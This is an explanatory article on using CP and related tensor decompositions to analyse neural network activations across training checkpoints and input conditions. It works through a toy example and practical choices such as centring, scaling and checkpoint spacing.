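# Tensor decompositions of neural network activations across training checkpoints and input conditions

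## The activation tensor and why one would decompose it

Tensor decomposition of neural network activations summarises how a network's internal signals change while it trains. A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. The number that a unit outputs for a given input is its activation. Researchers usually record activations one layer at a time, as a list called the activation vector. Here, "neuron" means any coordinate of that vector, which may be an ordinary hidden unit or one dimension of a transformer's residual stream. Transformers are the architecture behind today's language models, and the residual stream is the running vector to which each layer adds its output.

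Training adjusts a network's weights, which set how strongly its neurons affect one another, in many small steps. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one of those steps. A condition is one input, or one class of inputs averaged together, that every checkpoint receives. Running every checkpoint on every condition gives the activation $x_{ntc}$ of each neuron $n$ at checkpoint $t$ under condition $c$. An array with three or more indices is a tensor, and each index is one of its modes. With 1,000 neurons, 50 checkpoints and 200 conditions, the tensor holds ten million numbers, too many to read individually. Decomposing the tensor means writing it, at least approximately, as a combination of a few simple pieces.

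Decomposing the activation tensor is meant to show which groups of neurons come to respond to which inputs, and when in training this happens. This matters because much of what a network can do seems to depend on circuits, which are sets of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation. ICLR Blogposts' *How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks* describes a small example, a one-layer transformer that learns to add two numbers modulo 113. The network fits its training examples early, does badly on unseen ones for many passes through the data, and then improves abruptly. One explanation is that a subnetwork that memorises the training examples competes with another that implements the addition, and the second eventually takes over.

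The same post analyses training without looking at neurons. At each checkpoint, it treats the network's errors on a fixed set of unseen examples as a vector, then plots that vector's path through training. The path makes a sharp turn exactly when the network starts to generalise. The method can therefore identify when generalisation starts and on which examples the error changed, but not which neurons were responsible, because the table of errors has no neuron index.

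Researchers decompose activations to look for concepts inside models. The review of earlier work in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) lists principal component analysis, non-negative matrix factorisation and sparse autoencoders, all of which take a two-way table as input. Three-way decompositions over training are much rarer, and the few direct applications to artificial networks mostly involve small ones. Most experience with real data comes from brain recordings. The guarantees are algebraic and apply to any array of numbers that meets their assumptions.

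### A toy tensor

A small example is a tensor with 3 neurons, 3 checkpoints and 4 conditions. The conditions combine two yes-or-no properties of the input, $s$ and $u$, in the order $(s,u) = (1,1), (1,0), (0,1), (0,0)$. Two components generate all the activity. Each component is the outer product of one vector per mode, called its factors, so each of its entries is the product of one number from each factor.

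| | Neuron factor | Checkpoint factor | Condition factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
| Component 2 | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) |

Component 1 makes neurons 1 and 2 respond whenever $s = 1$, from checkpoint 2 onwards. Component 2 makes neurons 2 and 3 respond whenever $u = 1$, and it appears one checkpoint later. Adding the two gives one neuron-by-condition slice per checkpoint:

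$$
X_1=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
X_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad
X_3=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\2&1&1&0\\1&0&1&0\end{pmatrix}
$$

Neuron 2 belongs to both groups, so by checkpoint 3 it responds to both properties. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. According to *The geometry of cognition* (Bayones, Narain and Rossi-Pool, 2026), it is common in higher brain areas and is one reason neuroscientists study whole populations of neurons, not only single cells. The task for any decomposition is to recover the table of factors from the three slices.

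### PCA and the rotation problem

The usual first tool is principal component analysis (PCA). It subtracts each neuron's mean and finds the direction in neuron space along which the activity varies most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to that one, and so on. These directions are the columns of $Q$ in the factorization $C = Q\Lambda Q^T$, where $C$ is the neurons' covariance matrix and the diagonal entries of $\Lambda$ are the variances along the directions. Keeping the first $R$ directions approximates the centred data by a product $WB^T$, where $W$ has one column of neuron weights per direction and $B$ has each condition's scores along those directions.

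On the last slice of the toy tensor, PCA returns two directions, proportional to $(1,2,1)$ and $(1,0,-1)$, with 75% and 25% of the variance. Together they reproduce the centred slice exactly. But neither matches one of the neuron groups that generated the data, $(1,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$, so it would be a mistake to read them as features of the network. The scores also mix $s$ and $u$. Across the four conditions they are proportional to $(1,0,0,-1)$ and $(0,1,-1,0)$, so the first direction follows $s$ and $u together, and the second contrasts "$s$ without $u$" with "$u$ without $s$".

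The trouble lies in matrix factorisation itself. For any invertible $R \times R$ matrix $F$,

$$WB^T = (WF^{-1})(FB^T),$$

so every factorisation comes with infinitely many others that fit exactly as well. This is the rotation problem, though $F$ may stretch and shear as well as rotate. In the toy case, take $W$ and $B$ to hold the true factors and set

$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

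The neuron vectors become $(1,0,-1)$ and $(0,1,1)$, and the condition vectors become $(1,1,0,0)$ and $(2,1,1,0)$. The sum of the two outer products is still $X_3$.

PCA removes the ambiguity by requiring orthogonal directions ranked by variance. Kolda and Bader point out in *Tensor Decompositions and Applications* that the answer is unique only because of this constraint, and only if the variances all differ. But the factors in a network being trained need not be orthogonal. The true neuron factors of the toy tensor are not, because they share neuron 2. Neuroscientists have the same problem with PCA. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* does not rely on ordinary PCA because the method ignores the task variables and mixes them within each direction.

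Adding more data does not help if it is still arranged as a matrix. Laying the three slices side by side gives a 3 × 12 matrix, an unfolding of the tensor that merges the checkpoint and condition modes. PCA on that matrix gives a leading direction of about $(0.51, 0.81, 0.30)$, which is again a blend. The unfolding lets each direction have a different pattern over conditions at every checkpoint, so the matrix $F$ is no more constrained than before.

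Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC procedure*, distinguished descriptive factors, which need only summarise the data conveniently, from explanatory factors, which should correspond to real influences behind the data. Psychologists argued about this distinction for decades, with human intelligence as the standard example. An account with one general ability plus many unrelated skills fits the correlations between test scores as well as an account with several correlated abilities, but the two accounts imply different effects of brain damage. Two factorisations of the same activations can similarly differ in which neurons one would have to switch off to remove a behaviour.

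The usual remedy was to rotate the factors towards "simple structure", in which each measurement depends strongly on only a few of them. Harshman objected that if the real influences are not simple in this sense, the criterion distorts them, and does so in the same way across studies. The same objection applies to looking for the simplest set of directions in a network. Finding the same component in five training runs is therefore good evidence that something stable is there, but weaker evidence that the component represents it accurately.

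### What the checkpoints add

The way out that Harshman developed came from Raymond Cattell, who in 1944 proposed comparing the same measurements on two occasions. A real factor should keep its pattern while its influence rises or falls, so that all its loadings (the weights of the measurements on that factor) change in the same proportion. An arbitrary mathematical blend has no reason to behave like that. Harshman built the idea into the model itself, with any number of occasions. In the language of networks, neurons take the place of the psychologist's tests, conditions take the place of the people who sat them, and checkpoints are the occasions:

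$$x_{ntc} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{R} w_{nr}\,a_{tr}\,b_{cr}, \qquad\text{or, one slice at a time,}\qquad X_t \approx W\,\mathrm{diag}(a_{t1},\dots,a_{tR})\,B^T .$$

This is the CP decomposition. $W$, $A$ and $B$ are its factor matrices, one per mode, each with a column for each of the $R$ components. The slices share $W$ and $B$, and only the strengths $a_{tr}$ vary between checkpoints.

That sharing rules out the false solutions. To reproduce $X_2$, the alternative pair that reproduced $X_3$ may change only its strengths, say to $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Neuron 1 has the row $(1,1,0,0)$ in $X_2$, which forces $\alpha = 1$. Neuron 2 then needs $\beta\,(2,1,1,0)$ to equal $(1,1,0,0)$, which is impossible for any $\beta$. The true pair reproduces $X_2$ with strengths 1 and 0. The checkpoints distinguish the two pairs because the strengths of the true components change differently over training. If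 both components had appeared at checkpoint 2 and stayed equally strong, $X_3$ would be a copy of $X_2$ and the ambiguity would remain. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, describe the conditions for a unique CP decomposition as mild, and a theorem by Joseph Kruskal makes them precise.

A unique CP decomposition can still be wrong, because CP assumes that a component involves the same neurons in the same proportions at every checkpoint where it is active, and a network in training may well break that assumption. Early results on real data were mixed. Harshman describes a 1954 study of hunger and thirst in rats that used Cattell's original procedure, which could handle only orthogonal factors. Cattell doubted that it had given a meaningful solution, whereas the ordinary simple-structure method gave recognisable drives.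 Harshman's more general version did better on speech data consisting of four frequencies measured in 11 people saying 8 vowels. It extracted three factors that matched what phoneticians already knew about vowel quality.

### Where the methods come from

Frank Hitchcock wrote tensors as sums of outer products in 1927, but Kolda and Bader recount that the idea drew little attention until Ledyard Tucker's psychology papers of the 1960s. In 1970 Carroll and Chang published the CP model as CANDECOMP and Harshman published it as PARAFAC, and the name CP combines the two. Chemists began using tensor methods in 1981, typically on fluorescence measurements indexed by emission wavelength, excitation wavelength and sample (Kolda, 2019). Joachim Möcks rediscovered CP for brain imaging in 1988. Neuroscientists who record many cells at once can arrange their data as a third-order tensor of neurons, conditions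 and times, as *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* does to compare visual and motor cortex. When an animal is learning, they can index the data by neuron, time within the trial, and trial. Trials then correspond to a network's checkpoints, and a component's trial factor shows how its strength changes with practice. Alex Williams and colleagues popularized this version in 2018 as tensor component analysis and also applied it to a recurrent network during training. A talk abstract in the Flatiron Institute's *Flatiron Seminars 2023* (2023) describes the method as widely adopted in systems neuroscience since then. *Dynamic organization of cerebellar climbing fiber response and synchrony* provides a close biological parallel to checkpoints, with recordings from three stages of learning under four combinations of cue and response.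 Four components covered about half the variance in 6,445 response profiles, and one of them, strong on hits and weak on false alarms, grew during learning. Learning stage was not a mode of that tensor, so the growth appeared in the coefficients of the neurons recorded at each stage.

Three methods from this tradition suit an activation tensor: CP, Tucker decomposition and demixed PCA. CP requires each component to keep one pattern over neurons and one over conditions, so that only its strength changes between checkpoints. Tucker decomposition requires only that a few basis vectors summarise each mode, and a small core tensor specifies how those vectors combine. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) presented demixed PCA for brain recordings. This method requires labels for variables that the analyst names in advance. It splits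 the activity into a part for each variable or interaction, then finds a few directions for each part.

Borsoi and colleagues note that Tucker decomposition, with its looser requirement, has efficient and stable algorithms but is not unique, so the rotation problem returns in every mode. CP can be unique, but computing it is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Demixed PCA would suit the toy tensor well because $s$ and $u$ are known. For a language model, nobody has a complete list of the variables that matter, and demixed PCA would not give a separate part to a circuit that responds to an unlisted variable.

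## Collecting and preparing the activations

### Units and token positions

Researchers can record activations at three main places in a transformer: the hidden units, the attention heads and the residual stream. The hidden units are in each layer's feed-forward block, which applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, so it makes sense to study them one at a time. Attention heads move information from one token (a word or piece of a word) to another. There are fewer heads than hidden units, and researchers often describe circuits in terms of heads. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed heads through training in two models from Pythia, a family of English language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters and many public checkpoints. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so it is the safest choice when nobody knows where a circuit will form, but it does not show which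 part of the network added a given signal.

A single residual-stream dimension may mean little by itself, but this is less of a problem for CP because rotating the neuron axes by the same matrix at every checkpoint rotates the neuron factors without changing the checkpoint factors, the condition factors or the squared error.

Many transformers normalise the residual stream before each block reads it, so researchers can record the vector before or after normalisation. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers or regressions on activations, to recover the grammatical links between words. The best probe scored 0.7755 on raw vectors and 0.7741 on normalised ones. The gap exceeded 0.015 only in the deepest layers, where raw norms grow sharply. The two versions therefore seem to hold much the same information,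 but the choice can still affect a tensor decomposition fitted by squared error, which cannot learn to ignore scale as a probe can.

The network produces one activation vector per token, so the experimenter must also choose a token position. For a prompt that calls for an answer, the last token is the natural choice. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the model's preference for "are" or "is" at the end of prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet". The first token is a poor choice. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes a few residual-stream dimensions whose values are hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual. These values occur mostly at the first token and hardly depend on the input, and they would dominate an average over all the tokens in a prompt. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*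 (2026) used two controls for this, reading only the second position and normalising each token's vector before pooling. The affected position varied between training runs in McClendon and colleagues' experiments, so it is worth checking in each model.

### Checkpoints

Researchers who train their own network can save checkpoints as often as they like, but those studying large language models depend on the checkpoints the developers released. The checkpoint schedules below come from He and colleagues and from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026).

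| Model | Public checkpoints from pretraining |
|---|---|
| Pythia (all sizes) | 154: step 0, doublings from 1 to 512, then every 1,000 steps to 143,000 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Include steps 150, 600, 700, 850, 900 and 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | About every 4 billion tokens, with none between steps 0 and 1,000 |
| Apertus 8B | About every 210 billion tokens |
| TinyLlama | First one after initialisation at step 5,000 |
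| SmolLM3 | Every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens |

According to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026), each Pythia training step processes 2,097,152 tokens, for a total of about 300 billion over the whole run.

Logarithmic spacing is useful because much happens early in training. He et al. found that Pythia's output weights reorganise between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. Twenty evenly spaced checkpoints would be about 7,500 steps apart and miss that window. But a pure doubling schedule has only four checkpoints between step 10,000 and the end. Most studies combine logarithmic and even spacing. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 27 Pythia checkpoints, with doublings up to step 512, then steps 1,000 and 3,000, and every 10,000 steps from 13,000. *What do Language Models Learn and When?*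 (2026) took about 20 checkpoints per model from at most the first trillion tokens to compare model families.

CP does not use the order or spacing of checkpoints, so shuffling the slices only reorders the entries of the checkpoint factors. Spacing still affects the fit because the squared error is a sum over slices, which gives more weight to periods of training with more checkpoints. In the full Pythia schedule, the first 512 steps supply 11 of the 154 slices, so they have little influence on the fit. If steps 1, 2 and 4 barely differ, nearly the same data is counted three times but adds almost nothing that helps distinguish components.

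Even the Pythia schedule has no public checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000, and induction mostly develops in that interval. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence by copying what came next the first time. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined five Pythia suites and found that the induction score rose from 0.019 at step 512 (1.07 billion tokens) to 0.93 at step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion). Two components that both appear in this gap and keep a constant ratio afterwards would have proportional checkpoint factors, which is the case where the toy tensor became ambiguous. The remedy is to train a small model oneself and save it more often.

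*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* reports only 25 of 35 planned checkpoints, because some OLMo 2 files were unavailable or failed. Leaving out a checkpoint's whole slice does not harm the CP model, so missing checkpoints need not be interpolated. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) ran every Pythia model in 32-bit arithmetic because of a known issue with the 16-bit precision used in training.

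### Conditions

The simplest design treats every prompt as its own condition. This keeps all the detail, but some components may then reflect individual words. Averaging over a class of prompts gives a smaller and cleaner table. Neuroscientists average over repeated trials to reduce noise, since an animal's neurons respond differently each time. A trained network with its random elements switched off gives the same activations whenever it receives the same prompt, so here averaging removes differences between prompts. That is useful if the differences are irrelevant, but it weakens the signal from any circuit that responds to only some of the prompts.

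When comparing checkpoints, it is safer to define conditions by the input alone. Brain studies often define them partly by what the animal did. *Dynamic organization of cerebellar climbing fiber response and synchrony*, for example, separated hits from false alarms. But "prompts the model gets right" is a different set of prompts at each checkpoint, so the average could change even if no neuron's response to any prompt did. Outputs can also lag behind internal states. He and colleagues found that at step 1,000, the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model ranked the wrong verb, "is", above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". When they read the same hidden state with the final checkpoint's output weights, "are" ranked higher. Sorting prompts by the model's answers would have counted this one as a failure even though the hidden state already contained the relevant information.

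A balanced design crosses the variables of interest, so that every value of one occurs equally often with every value of the others. For verb agreement, one could cross the number of the subject (key or keys) with the number of the noun in between (cabinet or cabinets) for each of 16 noun pairs, which makes 2 × 2 × 16 = 64 conditions. If the toy tensor is unbalanced, with only the conditions $(s,u) = (1,1)$ and $(0,0)$, both components have the condition factor $(1,0)$. The tensor then reduces to one neuron-by-checkpoint matrix, and the rotation problem returns. Even in a balanced design, other features of the wording may be confounded with a variable. For this reason, He and colleagues also trained classifiers on the prompt's tokens alone, to see how much surface features could explain.

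### Matching neurons within and between runs

The tensor has a single neuron index for all checkpoints, which assumes that neuron 207 at one checkpoint is the same neuron at the next. This is literally true within one training run, because training changes each neuron's weights in small steps and never reorders the neurons.

A hidden unit's index can't be used to match it to a unit in a run that started from a different random seed. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a given role can end up at any index. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about weights, noting that comparing weight matrices entry by entry may work along one training run but fails for models trained separately.

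McClendon and colleagues found that in one run of Pythia-410M, the three dimensions with the largest activations kept the top three places from about step 4,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Three runs with different seeds had no top-three dimension in common. In a smaller model, the largest activation moved from dimension 221 to 308 and then to 207 before it settled at around step 5,000. Each index referred to the same neuron throughout, but the largest activation moved from one neuron to another, and CP cannot represent a feature that changes direction like this as a single component.

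Several seeds are still useful for checking whether a result repeats. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* lists ten Pythia runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, and five runs each of GPT-2 small and medium. There are a few ways to use them:

- Decompose each run separately and compare only the checkpoint and condition factors, whose indices do mean the same thing in every run. This assumes the least.
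- Stack the runs along the neuron mode, so that two runs of 512 neurons give 1,024 rows. Nobody has to match neurons, but the runs must share one set of checkpoint factors and therefore develop on the same schedule. For induction in Pythia this is plausible, since all five suites in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* jumped at the same point. It is less plausible if the training settings differ. He and colleagues made the output weights of small models develop earlier just by raising those weights' learning rate.
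- Align the runs first, by pairing hidden units whose responses to the shared conditions correlate best, or by finding the rotation that best maps one residual stream onto the other. Two networks may divide the same job among different numbers of neurons, though, and a flexible alignment can create some of the agreement it is supposed to test.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid matching by using a similarity score that gives the same result however a network's weights are arranged. The score works only for networks that replace the usual nonlinear functions with multiplication.

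### Centring

Analysts usually subtract a mean before decomposing a tensor, and the choice of mean can change the number of components. In the toy tensor, the first component has checkpoint factor $(0,1,1)$ and condition factor $(1,1,0,0)$, and the second has checkpoint factor $(0,0,1)$ and condition factor $(1,0,1,0)$.

| Mean subtracted | Effect on the toy tensor | Components needed |
|---|---|---|
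| Each neuron's mean over conditions, separately at each checkpoint | Condition factors become $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ | 2 |
| Each neuron's mean over checkpoints, separately for each condition | Checkpoint factors become $(-\tfrac23,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$ and $(-\tfrac13,-\tfrac13,\tfrac23)$ | 2 |
| Each neuron's mean over all checkpoints and conditions | Subtracts $\tfrac13$, $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac16$ from neurons 1, 2 and 3 everywhere | 3 |
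| One mean for the whole tensor | Subtracts $\tfrac13$ from every entry | 3 |

Subtracting the mean along a single mode keeps the CP form, because it only shifts each component's factor for that mode. The last two choices subtract a new outer product, which CP needs an extra component to describe. The third choice is the easiest mistake to make, since ordinary PCA does the same thing to an unfolded tensor. It also fills the first checkpoint, where the toy network does nothing, with negative numbers. The second choice keeps the number of components but also produces these negative numbers, so component 1 seems to be present with reversed sign before it has formed.

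The first choice is best for most purposes because it leaves the neuron and checkpoint factors unchanged and removes activity that is the same in every condition. In a language model, that includes much of the very large activations, which barely depend on the input. But it discards each neuron's average level at each checkpoint, which demixed PCA keeps as a separate part due to training step.

### Scaling

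Activations tend to grow as a network trains. In *Progressive Residual Warmup for Language Model Pretraining* (2026), the activation norms of a standard 1.3-billion-parameter transformer rose quickly during the first 20,000 steps. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (2020) found that the norm of the weights in the language model T5 grew with the square root of training time. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, 2025) showed that the few very large activations in Pythia also develop during training.

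Activations do not always grow during training, however. McClendon and colleagues took a model near its peak activation size and continued training it in several ways. With weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, the median activation fell by 11% under a constant learning rate and by 18% under a decreasing one. Without weight decay, it kept rising. The norm is therefore worth plotting at every checkpoint before deciding how to scale the activations.

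Large checkpoints dominate a squared-error fit. If activations are ten times larger at the end of training than at the start, a 10% error at the end costs as much as missing the first checkpoint completely. The usual remedy is to divide each checkpoint's slice by its own root-mean-square size $s_t$. He and colleagues did this with output weights, so that checkpoints with larger entries would not dominate. In the CP model, it has a simple effect:

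$$\frac{X_t}{s_t} \approx W\,\mathrm{diag}\!\left(\frac{a_{t1}}{s_t},\dots,\frac{a_{tR}}{s_t}\right)B^T .$$

Only the checkpoint factors change, but they now measure a component's strength relative to everything else. If all activity doubles, every factor looks flat. In the toy tensor, after centring over conditions, component 1 appears to weaken by 29% between checkpoints 2 and 3, but only because component 2 arrives; its true strength is constant. Multiplying the fitted factors by $s_t$ restores the original scale, so the divisors should always be saved. This doesn't undo the change in weighting. A checkpoint with very little structured activity still counts as much as any other, and the fit may use components to model its noise.

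Whether the growth matters depends on where in the network the activations are recorded. In a transformer that normalises the residual stream before each block, the next block responds mainly to the direction of the vector, so uniform growth hardly affects what it computes. Growth of one component relative to the others does matter, and per-checkpoint scaling preserves this relative growth.

Dividing each neuron's activations by a single constant, fixed over all of training, also preserves the CP form and stops a few large neurons from dominating. Z-scoring each neuron at each checkpoint subtracts its mean over conditions and divides by its standard deviation. This breaks the CP form because each neuron has a separate divisor at each checkpoint. In the toy tensor, z-scoring reduces neuron 2's response to $s$ by 29% at checkpoint 3, because that neuron has begun to respond to $u$ as well,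 but leaves neuron 1's response to $s$ unchanged. The two neurons' responses to $s$ no longer change in proportion, so CP needs three components instead of two.

### Two visualisation methods

The two visualisation methods that built this kind of tensor both use z-scoring. *Visualizing the PHATE of Neural Networks* (Gigante, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2019) introduced M-PHATE, which starts from a tensor with axes for epoch, hidden unit and sample. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so epochs correspond to checkpoints and samples to conditions. The method links each unit to units with similar responses in the same epoch, and to itself in other epochs. It then draws a map, usually in two dimensions, in which closely linked points lie near each other.

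The first test of M-PHATE used a network with three layers of 64 units that learned to recognise handwritten digits over 300 epochs. The points on the map moved far in early epochs and less later, and units that responded most to the same digit gradually came together. The map's rate of change had a correlation of 0.81 with that of the validation loss. The correlation was 0.25 for standard PHATE, the method M-PHATE builds on, which compares all points in the same way regardless of unit or epoch.

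Two further experiments concerned learning failures. In the first, networks learned five tasks in sequence, and the worst performers tended to reorganise their units abruptly at each switch. Stable grouping was associated with low final loss across nine combinations of training method and task format, but in the easiest format, the method with the least stable groups had the lowest loss. In the second, which compared digit networks, those that memorised more had less varied units, with a rank correlation of −0.98.

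Gigante and colleagues z-scored each unit at each epoch because constant offsets accounted for most of the variation in the raw tensor, and because the absolute size of an activation means little when the next layer can magnify it. Both reasons are sound for a map of which units behave alike. But a unit whose responses grow tenfold without changing their pattern does not move on the map, and a nearly silent unit counts as much as a strong one. M-PHATE therefore shows when groups of units reorganise, but not how strongly they respond. It also returns only positions on a map, without factors that would identify which inputs drive a group.

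Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, extended the method to recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time. Their version, MM-PHATE, adds time step as a fourth mode. Their main test used an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network, with 20 units. It was trained for 200 epochs to classify a monkey's arm movements into eight directions from its brain activity, and reached 74% validation accuracy. To save memory, they kept only the first 29 epochs and every fifth one after that, along with 100 of the 600 time steps.

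The map showed a reorganisation between about epochs 40 and 90, mostly at late time steps, as validation accuracy rose and levelled off. The units also fell into groups of 12 and 8. One group kept responding differently at different time steps, and a network built from that group alone was much more accurate than one built from the other. Xie and colleagues also checked the main pattern without the map, by probing the hidden states and by masking part of the input. Both checks suggested that later states came to hold more reliable information than earlier ones. A 30-unit LSTM trained for 1,000 epochs to recognise human activities also showed an early transition, at about epoch 7.

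MM-PHATE z-scores each unit at every time step and epoch, so it discards even more information than M-PHATE. For example, it removes a steady rise in a unit's activity that occurs in every trial, regardless of reach direction. All of this evidence comes from small networks.

### Size of the tensor

The tensor itself is usually small. Recording 512 neurons at 20 checkpoints under 64 conditions gives

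$$512 \times 20 \times 64 = 655{,}360$$

numbers, or about 2.6 megabytes in 32-bit precision. If each condition is a single prompt, collecting them takes 1,280 runs of the network. A CP model with five components would describe the same tensor with $5 \times (512 + 20 + 64) = 2{,}980$ numbers.

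## Fitting a CP model and choosing the number of components

The CP model, $X_t \approx W\,\mathrm{diag}(a_{t1},\dots,a_{tR})\,B^T$, fixes each component's pattern over neurons and conditions and lets only its strength $a_{tr}$ change during training. This strong assumption makes the description very compact. With $R=10$, the model describes the 512 × 20 × 64 tensor with $10\times 596=5{,}960$ numbers, or one for every 110 activations. Ten principal components of the 512 × 1,280 unfolding would require 17,920 numbers.

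A few of the 5,960 numbers are redundant, because multiplying a component's neuron factor by 10 and dividing its checkpoint factor by 10 leaves the component unchanged, as does reversing the sign of both. *Predictive reward-prediction errors of climbing fiber inputs integrate modular reinforcement learning*, a study of the cerebellum, scaled all three factors to unit length and stored each component's size separately. For training data, it is more convenient to scale only the neuron and condition factors and leave the size in the checkpoint factor, which then shows how the component grows over training.

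### Alternating least squares

The aim is to minimise the sum of squared differences between the tensor and the model. All three factor matrices are unknown and the model multiplies them together, so there is no direct formula for the answer. But if two of the matrices were known, finding the third would be ordinary linear regression. Alternating least squares (ALS), the standard algorithm, uses this fact:

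1. Choose $R$ and fill $A$ and $B$ with random numbers.
2. Hold $A$ and $B$ fixed and solve for $W$.
3. Hold $W$ and $B$ fixed and solve for $A$.
4. Hold $W$ and $A$ fixed and solve for $B$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the error barely changes, say by less than one part in a million.
6. Start again from other random numbers, perhaps 20 to 50 times, and keep the fit with the lowest error.

For step 2, let $X_{(N)}$ be the unfolding with one row per neuron and one column per pair of checkpoint and condition. Let $Z$ have one row per pair and one column per component, with entries $a_{tr}b_{cr}$. The model is then $X_{(N)}\approx WZ^T$, a regression of each neuron's activations on $R$ known predictors, and its solution is

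$$W = X_{(N)}Z\,(Z^TZ)^{-1},\qquad Z^TZ=(A^TA)*(B^TB),$$

where $*$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The matrix to invert is only $R\times R$, however many neurons there are. Steps 3 and 4 have the same form.

The toy tensor shows what the inverse is for. Suppose $A$ and $B$ already hold the true factors. Then

$$Z^TZ=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}*\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

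Multiplying neuron 1's activations by the two predictors gives raw scores of 4 and 1. Neuron 1 belongs only to component 1, but its score for component 2 is 1 because the two predictors overlap. Multiplying $(4,1)$ by the inverse of $Z^TZ$ corrects for the overlap and gives $(1,0)$, the true weights. Neuron 2's scores of $(5,3)$ become $(1,1)$, and neuron 3's scores of $(1,2)$ become $(0,1)$.

Each step finds the best value of one matrix given the others, so no step can raise the error. ALS can still settle in a poor local minimum, which is why the random restarts matter. It can also take thousands of rounds to converge when two components have nearly the same factors, because $Z^TZ$ is then nearly singular. The restarts take little compute. With ten components, one round on the 512 × 20 × 64 tensor takes about 20 million multiplications, a fraction of a second on a laptop.

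Diverging components are a more serious problem. Two components grow without limit in opposite directions, and their difference fits the data slightly better at every round. *Tensor network compressibility of convolutional models* (2024) reports that this often happens when researchers fit CP to the weights of image-recognition networks. It can easily happen with training data too. Suppose that one feature's neuron pattern and condition pattern both drift a little, so that after time $\tau$ they are $w+\tau\delta$ and $b+\tau\varepsilon$. If the drift is small enough to ignore the term in $\tau^2$, the slice at time $\tau$ is $wb^T+\tau(\delta b^T+w\varepsilon^T)$. For any large number $m$, two CP components come close to it:

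$$m\left(\tau+\tfrac1m\right)\left(w+\tfrac{\delta}{m}\right)\left(b+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{m}\right)^T-\;m\tau\,wb^T .$$

The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/m$ but never reaches zero, so increasing $m$ always improves the fit and no best two-component fit exists. An analyst who plotted the result would see two huge components with almost identical patterns and opposite signs, even though the network has only one modest feature that moves. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) reports that tensors without a best fit fill a positive volume of the space of all tensors, so they are not rare exceptions. The warning sign is a pair of components that are far larger than the data and nearly cancel each other. Lowering $R$, penalising large factors or forbidding negative entries can help.

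### Non-negative CP

Non-negative CP requires every entry of $W$, $A$ and $B$ to be zero or more. The algorithm is still ALS, but each regression must find the best non-negative weights. Setting the negative weights of an ordinary regression to zero can give different weights and raise the error.

Under this constraint, components cannot cancel each other, so they cannot diverge in the way just described. Tarasov and colleagues list greater stability and weaker conditions for uniqueness among the reasons to impose such constraints. The factors are also easier to interpret, since a neuron takes part in a component to some degree or not at all.

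The nonnegativity constraint suits activations that are never negative, such as firing rates and the outputs of ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero. It does little harm with GELU units, common in transformers, because their outputs never fall below about −0.17. Gated hidden units, which multiply two signals together, and residual-stream dimensions can both take large values of either sign. The constraint makes no sense for residual-stream dimensions, because rotating the neuron axes would change which patterns it allows.

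Non-negative CP also rules out centring over conditions, because centring would make about half of the values negative. Without centring, activity that is the same under every condition uses up at least one component. Suppression is also harder to see. Suppose a neuron normally outputs 2 and drops to 1 when $s=1$. An ordinary CP model can describe this as a constant plus a negative response to $s$, but a non-negative model has to describe it as a constant of 1 plus a component that is active when $s=0$. The analyst may then conclude that the neuron detects the absence of $s$. When a layer allows both versions, it is worth fitting both to check whether they group the neurons in the same way.

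### Choosing the number of components

Borsoi and colleagues define the rank of a tensor as the smallest number of components that reproduces it exactly. This rank is of little use for choosing $R$, partly because computing it is NP-hard. Tarasov and colleagues note that analysts therefore have to choose $R$ by rules of thumb. The rank would also be far too large. An arbitrary 512 × 20 × 64 tensor needs more than 1,100 components for an exact fit, and any small departure from the CP model raises the rank of real data toward that number.

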